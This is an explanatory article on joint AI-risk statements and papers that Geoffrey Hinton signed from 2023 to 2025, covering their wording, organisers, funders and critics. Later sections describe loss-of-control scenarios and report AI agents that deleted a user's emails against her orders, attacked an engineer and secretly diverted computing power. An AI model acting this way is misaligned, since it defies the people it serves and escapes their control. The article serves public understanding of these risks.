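# Joint statements and papers on AI risk signed by Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 to 2025

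## Hinton, the organisers and how an open letter works

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on artificial neural networks helped make today's AI systems possible. Between May 2023 and October 2025 he signed several joint documents about the dangers of advanced AI. The main ones are a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction (May 2023), the paper "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" in the journal *Science* (May 2024) and a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence (October 2025). The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the extinction statement, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit in Campbell, California, organised the call for a prohibition. Hinton and 24 co-authors wrote the *Science* paper under their own names, with no such organiser.

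### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton was born in London in 1947 and began researching neural networks in 1972 as a graduate student at the University of Edinburgh, according to *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), an article in *Fortune*. A neural network is a mathematical model loosely based on the brain. Its nodes hold values and influence one another through connections, and training strengthens or weakens those connections until the network does its task well.

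In 2013 Google paid $44 million for DNNresearch, a company Hinton had founded with two of his students, and he worked at Google for the next ten years. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook. The citation, printed in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award*, credits the three with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". Bengio signed all three main documents with Hinton, but LeCun signed none of them.

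Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, when he was 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", as DW reported in *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He told the *New York Times* that the company had been a "proper steward" of the technology, but his forecast for AI had changed. In March 2023 he told CBS that until quite recently he had expected general-purpose AI to be 20 to 50 years away, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. The extinction statement came out four weeks after he left.

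Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics in October 2024. In its *Press release* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences highlighted Hinton's Boltzmann machine, which he had developed from Hopfield's earlier network. Hopfield's network stores patterns and, given a damaged image, works step by step towards the stored image most like it. The Boltzmann machine learns from examples which features are characteristic of a kind of data. It can then classify images or produce new examples of the same kind.

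Hinton won neither prize for work on the risks of AI. His awards are good evidence that he understands how neural networks learn, but weaker evidence that he can judge how likely a disaster is or which law would prevent one. The signatories ask readers to trust their judgment on those two questions.

### The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute

Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in 2022. CAIS describes its mission in *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* as safety research, advocacy for safety standards and "field-building" (bringing more researchers into the subject). It runs a computing cluster and an introductory course on AI safety.

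Much of the Center for AI Safety's early money came from Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended a further $4,025,729 in April 2023, the month before the extinction statement. A last grant of $1,866,559 followed in October 2023, which Open Philanthropy called an "exit grant" and meant to cover about a year of running costs. The three grants came to about $11 million within twelve months. The organisation was barely a year old when it got the heads of the leading AI companies to sign the one-sentence statement.

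FLI is older and much richer. Five people founded it in 2014: the physicists Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the AI researcher Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, then a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists the same five as the board, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as president and chief executive. FLI aims to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, and has campaigned on nuclear and autonomous weapons as well as AI. It also had long experience with open letters. Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk signed one on AI safety in 2015, and a 2017 conference at Asilomar, California, produced a set of principles for AI research.

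Musk paid for FLI's first research grants. Its largest donor "by far", according to Future of Life Institute's *Finances*, is Vitalik Buterin, a programmer best known for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In 2021 he gave FLI cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million, part of which it treats as an endowment. FLI takes no money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build human-level AI, and it lists Musk's own firm among those it refuses. In 2025 it spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities and $5.8 million on media and outreach. It spent more on media and outreach than on its own staff.

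An endowment of this size frees FLI to make demands that the AI industry dislikes. It also means a very small group decides what those demands are. FLI says Buterin has no role in the decisions, but Tallinn, a past donor, is one of the five directors.

### The parts of an open letter

An open letter is a public text, usually run by one organisation, that people support by adding their names. The organiser drafts the text and decides who should act and what to demand of them. Before publication, it privately approaches well-known people, who become the first signatories and whose names the press will print. On launch day, it publishes the text with their names and often opens a web form where anyone can add their name to the public list.

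Most people who sign an open letter do not help write it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a letter calling for a pause in AI training. According to its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), FLI staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. Everybody else first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. They could accept or refuse the text, and some signed with reservations. Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, signed but said publicly that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. FLI's response to such cases was that not all signatories agreed with the letter "a hundred percent". A signature is therefore fair evidence that a person shares a text's main concern, but it does not reliably show that they agree with any particular clause.

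The public list also needs careful reading, because organisers check names in different ways. CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or through personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). FLI used an open form, and in March 2023 some false names got onto its list before launch. Specialist opinion has to be judged from the names at the top of the list, because a total in the tens of thousands measures public support.

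Many of the signatories had already voiced their worries in interviews. The organisers collected their names partly to create "common knowledge", according to the introduction to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else knows it. A researcher who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. Once hundreds of colleagues have publicly signed the same sentence, that researcher can see that they share the fear and that they know this about one another.

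Hinton's role varies across these documents. A signatory adopts a text that somebody else has written, as Hinton did with the extinction statement and the call for a prohibition. An endorser supports a text that other people sign or write, as he did in June 2024 with a letter by current and former employees of AI companies. A co-author, as Hinton was of the *Science* paper, shares responsibility for the writing and can fairly be asked to defend the argument and the details.

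### Extinction risk, loss of control and superintelligence

Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans, so the term does not cover a disaster that kills a billion people.

Loss of control means that AI systems pursue goals that people can no longer correct or stop. It could lead to extinction, but people could also survive it, perhaps with little say over their own future. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, if someone used an obedient system to design a weapon. Hinton has spoken of both misuse and loss of control. When he left Google he said that it was hard to see how to keep "bad actors" from misusing AI, and Prakash also quotes him as saying that companies should not scale the technology up further "until they have understood whether they can control it". After the Nobel announcement, the University of Toronto, where he is an emeritus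 professor, quoted him on "the threat of these things getting out of control".

Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks, depending on which of FLI's two definitions is used. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement for the October 2025 statement, describes it as AI that can outperform all humans at "most cognitive tasks". (FLI's website now dates the announcement to March 2026.) The note that introduces the statement is stricter and describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", as quoted in *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*, an article by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit. A system that beat every human at two thirds of these tasks and lost at the rest would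 be superintelligent under the announcement but not under the note. The choice of definition therefore greatly affects what the statement would prohibit.

A more modest term, frontier AI, refers to the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, so the systems it covers change with every new generation of models.

### The pause letter of March 2023

Hinton did not sign the letter that began the series of documents he later joined, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4, and was published a week after that date. Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by then, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Hinton was still at Google when it came out.

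The signatories called on "all AI labs" to stop training any system "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key actors. If the labs did not agree to one quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Newspapers used "pause", "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably for this demand, but a pause is a halt for a set time, a moratorium is a halt until further decision, and a ban is a prohibition, which may lapse when stated conditions are met.

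During the pause, labs and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors to check them, that would make any system which followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also contained a longer list of requests to developers and policymakers:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks to help tell real material from synthetic
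- auditing and certification
- legal liability for harm that AI causes
- public money for safety research
- institutions to cope with economic and political disruption

FLI believed that the leading labs would like to slow down but feared that rivals would overtake them. It argued that a joint public commitment to halt would remove this pressure. FLI said six months was too short for other countries to catch up, in response to the worry that they would. That answer is reasonable, but six months is also too short to set up a regulator or pass a liability law, and FLI conceded in the same document that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer".

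The threshold was also unclear. Nobody had a measure of how "powerful" a model is, and FLI suggested using the total amount of computation in a training run as a stand-in. But the letter gave no figure, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so a lab that wanted to comply would have had to guess the threshold. Sam Altman, who headed the letter's most obvious target, OpenAI, complained in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so "for some time".

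Other critics, including Timnit Gebru, argued that the letter overemphasised a science-fiction scenario at the expense of harms AI was already causing. Gebru had co-written a paper on the dangers of language models that the letter cites as evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of extinction from AI, thought a six-month pause was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

The letter collected 31,810 signatures, but no pause followed. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute told its newsletter readers that "a pause never materialized" and that the race between companies had, if anything, intensified. On the letter's first anniversary, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the race was still out of control and unregulated.

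Later training runs point the same way. *Data on AI Models*, from the research group Epoch AI, lists more than 30 models trained with about as much computation as GPT-4, the first model to pass 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One of them is Claude 3 Opus, which OpenAI's competitor Anthropic released in March 2024. Epoch AI's rough estimate for it, inferred from the model's test scores, is 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The count is imperfect evidence about the pause, since it extends well beyond the six months in question and includes models that only match GPT-4, but it does show that training at the scale where FLI wanted the labs to stop soon became common.

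### The three main documents

The numbers of signatories at launch are approximate. Complex's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Warn* gives more than 300 for the extinction statement. The count for the October 2025 statement rose quickly. People Matters, a trade publication citing NBC News, reported over 800 names on the Tuesday night before the launch. BetaKit counted more than 1,500 soon afterwards, and by the evening of 22 October the Future of Life Institute was announcing more than 15,000. A later newsletter from the Center for AI Safety gives over 50,000, and the total on the institute's website has since reached 134,015. The table uses the earliest figure for each statement, which is closest to the number of people the organisers had recruited themselves.

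| Document | Date | Organiser | Length | Demand | Names at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on AI Risk | 30 May 2023 | CAIS | One sentence, 22 words | Treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority | More than 300 signatories |
| "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" | May 2024 | None; published in *Science* | Journal article of a few pages | More safety research, and government oversight of frontier AI | 25 co-authors |
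| Statement on Superintelligence | 22 October 2025 | FLI | One sentence, 30 words, with an introductory note | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | More than 800 signatories |

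## The May 2023 statement on extinction risk

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, proposed the Statement on AI Risk as a single sentence instead of a long letter so that more experts could agree on it. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) collected the signatures and published them with the statement on 30 May 2023.

Krueger had worried about extinction for more than a decade by then. He discovered deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, through Hinton's online lectures in 2012, and went to Montreal to study under Bengio. He told Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (*Evidence*, 2026) that he had hoped to find that the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about the question. He said extinction was a "taboo topic" for most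 of his career, and researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it.

Politicians were already paying attention to AI by May 2023. On 16 May, Altman called for AI regulation before a US Senate subcommittee. A week before the statement's release, he and two other OpenAI executives proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*. CAIS released the statement to coincide with a US-EU trade and technology meeting in Sweden where AI regulation was on the agenda, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023).

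### Why CAIS kept it to one sentence

Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, explained to several reporters on launch day why the statement was so short. He told Roose that CAIS had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because a long list "dilutes the message". The aim was to unite people who shared a general worry about powerful AI but disagreed about the particular dangers or the remedies. He also told *Fortune* that in a longer text "people might object to small details" (Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He hoped the statement would prompt other people to think about policy.

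The pause letter had just drawn objections of that kind, including Altman's complaint that it lacked technical detail. Altman signed the new statement, although it had far less detail. Meyer observed that it "gets rid of that contentious pause business altogether".

CAIS gave two aims in a short introduction above the sentence. One was to help people voice concerns about "some of advanced AI's most severe risks", which CAIS said was still difficult. The other was to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. Hendrycks described the launch to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously expressed their fears only in private. He said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers".

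Both aims fit Krueger's account of the taboo. Oddly, the word "extinction" does not occur anywhere in the introduction.

### The 22 words

The one-sentence statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..."

The statement uses the word "mitigating," which means making a risk smaller or less severe. The word sets no target and implies a weaker commitment than "preventing" would. People can mitigate a risk while continuing the activity that causes it, so a company that trains ever larger models and also pays for safety research can say in good faith that it is mitigating the risk.

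The definite article in "the risk of extinction from AI" presupposes that there is such a risk, but the phrase doesn't specify its size. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand can sign alongside someone who puts it at one in two. "From AI" is equally broad, covering both a terrorist who designs a pathogen with an obedient system and a system that nobody can stop.

The "a" in "a global priority" makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI one priority among several. "Global" suggests cooperation between countries, and Hendrycks made the same point in the launch release when he compared the task to the international effort against nuclear war. But the statement does not assign the work to any government, company or international body.

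The word "alongside" in the statement is ambiguous. It may mean that AI is about as dangerous as pandemics and nuclear war, or only that governments should work on all three. The Center for AI Safety used the stronger reading in the headline of its own release, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". The wording supports only the weaker one, because a person could think nuclear war ten times as likely as AI to kill everybody and still want governments to work on both.

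Bruce Schneier, a well-known security expert, signed the statement on the weaker reading and overlooked the word "extinction". Two days after the launch, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. He had put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket" and had thought that equal effort on AI and on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines surprised him. He wrote that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and "should also learn not to sign on to group statements".

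Schneier may have read the statement carelessly, but if a professional who works on risk could misread 22 words, other signatories probably did too. His name was still on CAIS's list in October 2024. So a signature is good evidence that the signatory wants more work on the dangers of AI, and somewhat weaker evidence that they believe AI could kill everyone.

Later accounts have tended to omit this uncertainty. Anthony Aguirre of FLI, who also signed, told the Canadian committee in 2026 that the researchers and company heads had signed a statement "that AI presents an extinction risk to humanity". He immediately added that many of the people building AI put the odds at 10% to 20%. His paraphrase is close, because the original statement presupposes some risk. But the signatories did not agree on any odds, and a listener could easily have concluded that they had.

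The one-sentence statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, names no responsible party and proposes no measure. DW pointed out most of these omissions the day it was released. FLI's call for a six-month pause, by contrast, was specific enough that anyone could see afterwards that the labs had not met it. The May statement contains no promises to break, and no later event could prove that governments had done what it asks. A commenter on the LessWrong forum thread *Statement on AI Extinction* thought this unavoidable and called saying little "essential" to getting such a comprehensive list of signatories.

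### The signatories

Roose counted more than 350 names at launch. They included over 100 professors of AI, and the Center for AI Safety drew attention to several groups in its release:

- the heads of three leading AI companies: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- the authors of the standard textbook on AI, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, and co-authors of the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning
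- three winners of the Turing Award: Hinton, Bengio and the cryptographer Martin Hellman
- scientists behind well-known systems, such as David Silver (the Go program AlphaGo) and Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI's GPT models)
- AI professors from Chinese universities
- scholars who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology

Most of the experts who signed are AI specialists, and their signatures bear on whether AI is dangerous. Comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war takes other expertise, and some signatories are better placed than Hinton to judge that comparison. They include Allison Macfarlane, a former chair of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Angela Kane, a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and Stephen Luby, who studies infectious diseases at Stanford. The signatures from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences support the call for a "global"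 priority, because critics could have replied to a purely Western list that China would carry on regardless.

CAIS said in its release that "Leaders from Meta have not signed". Those leaders included LeCun, who ran Meta's AI research. Musk and Wozniak, the most famous signatories of the pause letter, did not sign either. Two less senior Meta employees did sign, a research scientist and a director of marketing science. CAIS lists the director under "AI Scientists". It puts every other signatory in either that category or "Other Notable Figures", which includes a former prime minister of Nepal, the musician Grimes and several professors of computer science. Any count of scientists based on these labels will therefore be rough.

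The order of the names also matters, because reporters quote from the top. In the Center for AI Safety's list as of October 2024, 20 of the first 50 signatories held posts at companies developing AI. Among the next 50, about seven did, and university professors were the largest group. A newspaper reader who saw only the first few names would have thought the statement came from the AI industry, which helps explain the suspicion that followed.

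### Marketing and regulatory capture

"Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," said Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Part of the suspicion is that the warning serves as marketing, because a product that might end the world sounds extraordinarily powerful to investors and customers. The columnist Brian Merchant had made this case against Altman in March, and the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) repeated it when the statement came out.

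The other part is regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Alex Kantrowitz, a technology writer, suggested that the media campaign might be linked to AI executives' calls for regulation. Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and then had a say in the laws. Large companies also gain from costly rules because they can pay for lawyers and audits that start-ups often cannot afford. Altman supported a rule of this kind, which would have required makers of the most capable models to hold a government licence.

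In 2026, a Canadian member of parliament asked Krueger what to make of companies that warn about their own products and keep building them. According to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he replied that calling the statement a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concern is decades old and predates both OpenAI and Anthropic. He allowed that the company heads might sometimes exaggerate to "hype up their product", but said they were mostly frightened people in a race who want somebody to stop it but do not believe anyone can. He also listed less flattering motives, including "the desire to make tons of money".

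The marketing theory is a weak explanation of where the statement came from. An academic had the idea, a nonprofit organized it, and most signatories do not sell AI. Hinton had left a well-paid job at Google four weeks earlier. Kantrowitz complained that CAIS's funding was opaque, and the nonprofit did not immediately respond when the *Los Angeles Times* asked about it. But its largest known grants came from Open Philanthropy, which is not an AI company. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, signed the statement, so the funder did have a stake in the cause, though not the one Kantrowitz suspected.

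The critics make a much stronger case that the statement helped the companies. Meyer argued that the lack of detail was "no doubt a big draw" for Altman and for Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, because the statement advertised the power of their technology without limiting their options. This fits the conduct of the three company heads, who had not signed the call for a pause, which would have delayed them by six months, but did sign a statement that required nothing of them. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people who shout "hold me back!" in a quarrel. Even so, the companies' gain does not show that the warning is false.

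Regulatory capture in the strict sense also requires a rule, and the statement proposes none. The charge better fits Altman's licensing plan or his response to the European Union's AI law. DW reported that he had threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe over that law, then partly withdrawn the threat, while calling for regulation elsewhere.

### Harms that AI already causes

Timnit Gebru, who founded DAIR, objected to the attention the statement drew to AI systems acting on their own. She found it especially galling coming from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Human Rights Watch argued that scientists should concentrate on the known risks of AI rather than distract people with speculative ones. Emily Bender, a computational linguist, wrote that people should worry about the "real harms" that corporations do in the name of AI rather than about Skynet,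 the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. DAIR counted exploited labour, stolen data and AI's energy use among those harms, and wanted regulators to focus on transparency and accountability.

Hendrycks replied that bias, misinformation, malicious use, cyberattacks and weaponisation were all "important and urgent" and that societies can manage several risks at once. Popular Science also quotes his view that it would be as reckless to attend only to present harms as to ignore them. Scott Niekum, a signatory who runs a robotics and AI safety laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, spoke of both near-term effects on minority populations and long-term catastrophe in an interview published by Michigan Public (2023).

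Bill McKibben, who has campaigned on climate change for decades, had more reason than most to fear that the statement would be a distraction, since it does not mention climate change. Meyer asked him whether he was drawing attention away from his own cause. McKibben answered that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years before, and was "always hopeful that we might actually address one of these challenges" in time. In his view, people should act on a warning before the damage is plain, and seeing the climate warnings ignored gave him reason to support this one.

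Hendrycks's "yes/and" argument is logically sound, and the word "alongside" in the statement is consistent with it. The argument is less convincing when applied to newspapers and parliaments, which have limited time and can let one dramatic story crowd out several dull ones. CAIS also chose the dramatic story. Hendrycks named present harms in his interviews and in the press release, but the widely reprinted 22-word statement mentions none of them. He could have answered much of Gebru's objection by adding a clause, though the statement would then have been longer than he wanted.

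Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan made a more careful case, which Schneier quotes with approval. They thought most signatories believe that runaway AI is some way off and will require a scientific advance nobody can yet foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks should get more weight, even if they would not cause extinction: concentrated harm to particular groups, growing inequality, and the use of AI by "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations".

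A government can reasonably deal with discrimination and surveillance first if runaway AI is thirty years away, but it has to deal with both at once if runaway AI is only five years away. Krueger, who helped organise the warning, has since told the Canadian committee that progress had exceeded almost everybody's expectations and that superintelligence was about five years off unless somebody intervened. Krueger is a campaigner, but Hinton's own forecast had already shortened before he signed.

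### How AI could cause extinction

Roose noted that researchers who predict disaster "sometimes stop short of explaining how" it would happen. A week after the statement's launch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote in a letter to his newsletter readers, *Existential Risk?* (2023), that he really respected some of the signatories, and he asked for a conversation about the realistic risks.

CAIS left specific dangers out of the statement but described them elsewhere. Hendrycks sent CBS a list of "numerous pathways", which the journalist Dan Bova summarised in *Entrepreneur*. The list included bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, misinformation on a global scale, and a dependence on AI so deep that people could no longer simply shut the systems down. The CAIS website listed eight categories of danger, including AI-designed chemical weapons and artificial minds that evolve beyond human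 control.

Shortly before the launch CAIS had also publicised an argument by Bengio, which DW set out in some detail. Bengio starts from a system that can pursue goals by acting in the real world. In 2023 such systems worked mostly in closed settings like chess and Go. He then describes four ways in which its goals could come to clash with human interests:

1. A malicious person tells the system to do harm.
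2. The designers specify a goal badly, and the system draws the wrong conclusion about what they want.
3. The system adopts subgoals that help it towards a legitimate target but at too great a cost to people.
4. Competition between systems favours the selfish ones, much as natural selection does among animals.

Hendrycks's list answers the complaint that the signatories had no mechanism in mind, but it is less clear whether the mechanisms could cause extinction. Misinformation can wreck an election but would not wipe out humanity, and dependence on AI is dangerous mainly because it makes other failures harder to stop. Hendrycks called the items pathways to "societal-scale risks", which can fall far short of extinction. An engineered pathogen or a superintelligent system with the wrong goals could in principle kill everyone, so the case for the word "extinction" has to rest on those two.

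In 2026, Krueger told the committee some of the missing steps in the scenario where an AI system has the wrong goals. He said developers can give a system the goals they intend only approximately, and a small error might be enough to make a superintelligent system take the resources people need to survive and use them for its own ends. He also described a slower scenario with no sudden loss of control, in which AI replaces people throughout the economy and then in politics, until it makes decisions too quickly for anyone to take a meaningful part. Both scenarios assume that someone builds superintelligence before anyone has found a reliable way to set its goals.

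One of Bengio's assumptions has come true since 2023. AI systems now act in the real world, and some of them act against the wishes of the people who run them. In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) collected three cases from three consecutive weeks. An AI agent published an attack on a software engineer who had rejected its code. Another deleted the emails of an AI safety director at Meta in bulk while she repeatedly ordered it to stop. A third, in China, secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. These are real failures of control and they support the early steps of the argument, but they fall far short of killing everyone and don't help us estimate how likely extinction is.

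### First reactions and Krueger's verdict

Hendrycks told the Australian broadcaster ABC that CAIS had released the statement because the public "deserves to know what the stakes are", as Vincent reported in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*. Governments responded within days. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, shared the statement on Twitter and wrote, "The government is looking very carefully at this." When a reporter asked about the statement, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called AI one of the most powerful technologies of the time and said that to seize its opportunities "we must first mitigate its risks".

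Neither Jean-Pierre nor Sunak committed a government to anything. Jean-Pierre did not mention extinction, and her answer was general enough to apply to other AI risks, such as faked videos. Sunak went further by attaching his name to a text about extinction, and within months his government was organising a summit on AI safety. A head of government had publicly taken the subject seriously, which was roughly the aim set out in the statement's introduction.

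Krueger gave his own verdict on 2 February 2026, before the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. He called 2023 a "watershed moment" and said that the perspective he holds had become more popular over time. But he told the members that the world "is not yet taking the steps that are needed" to reduce the risk of extinction. He put some of the blame on the growing power of AI companies after the release of ChatGPT, which made them harder to regulate. (He dated that release to 2023, although OpenAI had launched ChatGPT in November 2022, six months before the statement.)

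Krueger, who initiated the statement, has since demanded more than it did. He spent six months helping to set up the British government's AI Safety Institute and left in early 2024. According to Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he has since described many of the methods in use as "silly" and "BS". He also founded a nonprofit called Evitable to end the race to superintelligence. In January 2026 he wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that extinction could be more likely than not. The title closely follows the 2023 statement but replaces "global" with "overriding". It also drops the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, since in his view all other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct".

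The essay also proposes an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, whereas the statement proposed no measures. He told the committee that the most robust way to stop the race would be to stop making advanced AI chips and stop building and maintaining the factories that produce them.

Krueger is a good source on how what researchers dare to say has changed, because he worked in the field before and after the change. He is a less neutral judge of what governments have done, because he wants chip production to end and will count almost any lesser measure as a failure. But the statement did not ask for an end to chip production, and Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei would hardly have signed it if it had.

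## The 2024 Science paper on managing extreme risks

The extinction statement proposed no measures against the danger it named. Five months later, Hinton, Bengio and 22 co-authors proposed some in a preprint, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*. They released it on 24 October 2023, a week before the first international AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England. Stuart Russell, one of the co-authors, told TIME that governments now understood the risks and were asking AI researchers, "What is to be done?" The journal *Science* published a revised version of the paper on 20 May 2024, the day before a second summit opened in Seoul.

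### From preprint to journal article

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) changed the title to *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, adding the word "extreme", although both versions also discuss lesser harms such as discrimination. Trevor Darrell, who works on computer vision at Berkeley, joined as the 25th author. The preprint lists Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, the last two authors listed, as equal contributors. The University of Oxford's press release for the journal version, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks* (2024), lists the same two for interviews, so they probably did much of the drafting.

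One co-author, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, died two months before the article came out, but his name stayed on it. Someone involved in the paper seems to have explained this decision in a comment on the Alignment Forum, below the abstract that Bengio and colleagues posted there. The commenter recalled, with an "if I remember right", that the other authors had not approved the final edits either. Hinton is therefore responsible for the paper's argument and demands, but perhaps not for its exact wording.

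The demands became stricter between the two versions.

| Demand | Who must act | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety's share of AI research budgets | Large technology companies and public funders | At least one third | At least one third |
| Expert oversight bodies | Governments | Technical expertise and authority to act fast | The same, with far more money and staff |
| Access to unreleased models | Regulators and developers | Regulators test models before deployment | External auditors examine models from the start of development |
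| Rules tied to what AI can do | Governments | Safety standards that depend on capabilities | Requirements that tighten automatically at capability milestones |
| Safety cases | Frontier developers, with governments as judges | Absent | Developers must show that their plans keep risk acceptable |
| If-then commitments | Major AI companies | Detailed and open to independent scrutiny | The same, and regulators turn the best ones into standards |
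| Licences for exceptionally capable systems | Governments | Be prepared to require them | The same |
| Power to stop | Governments | Pause development | Halt development and deployment |

Both versions also call for legal liability, whistleblower protection, incident reporting, a register of frontier systems and monitoring of supercomputer use. BetaKit's *Hinton, Bengio, among 24 expert signatories with policy-focused AI recommendations* describes a policy supplement to the preprint that already proposed letting regulators audit and pause AI development.

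### Why the authors expect rapid progress

The case for rapid progress rests largely on money and computing power. Bengio and colleagues wrote that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling every year. Chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective a year, and training algorithms 2.5 times more efficient. The authors do not combine the three figures, but the gains multiply, because a company with three times the money can buy chips that do more work per dollar and run better algorithms on them:

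3 × 1.4 × 2.5 = 10.5

On these figures, each year's largest training run would be equivalent to about ten of the previous year's, and after three years the factor would exceed 1,000. The algorithm figure came from a study of computer vision, so it was only a rough guide to language models.

"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" also says that technology companies had the cash to make the latest training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. It cites the $113.8 billion in cash and securities that Google's parent company, Alphabet, held at the end of 2022, and compares this with estimates of GPT-4's training cost that range from $50 million to more than $100 million. At $100 million a run, a hundredfold increase would cost $10 billion, which Alphabet could afford. A thousandfold increase would cost $100 billion, nearly everything it held, so the upper figure is a limit rather than a forecast.

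AI also speeds up its own development. Programmers were already using AI assistants to write code, collect training data and design chips. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" argued that there was no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, since AI had already passed it in strategy games and in predicting how proteins fold. AI can also work faster than people, and its owners can make millions of copies of it.

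"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" cautiously concludes from this that people "must take seriously the possibility" that general-purpose AI will outperform humans across many critical domains in the current decade or the next, which means by the end of the 2030s. A possibility is enough for the argument because the paper also holds that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. Someone who thinks early regulation is very expensive can accept every figure above and still reject the paper's demands.

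### How people could lose control

Many of the harms in the paper need no independent action by an AI system. A government can use AI for surveillance and a criminal can use it for fraud. The authors treat autonomous systems, which pursue goals and act in the world, as a separate danger because nobody has to intend the harm. GPT-4 was not built as an autonomous system, but developers soon connected it to web browsers, laboratory tools and other AI models. The authors then describe how such a system could escape control:

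1. The system acquires a goal that its developers did not want. A malicious person may put it there, or it may come from training. Developers train a system with a reward signal that captures their aims only roughly, and on examples that never cover every situation it will meet.
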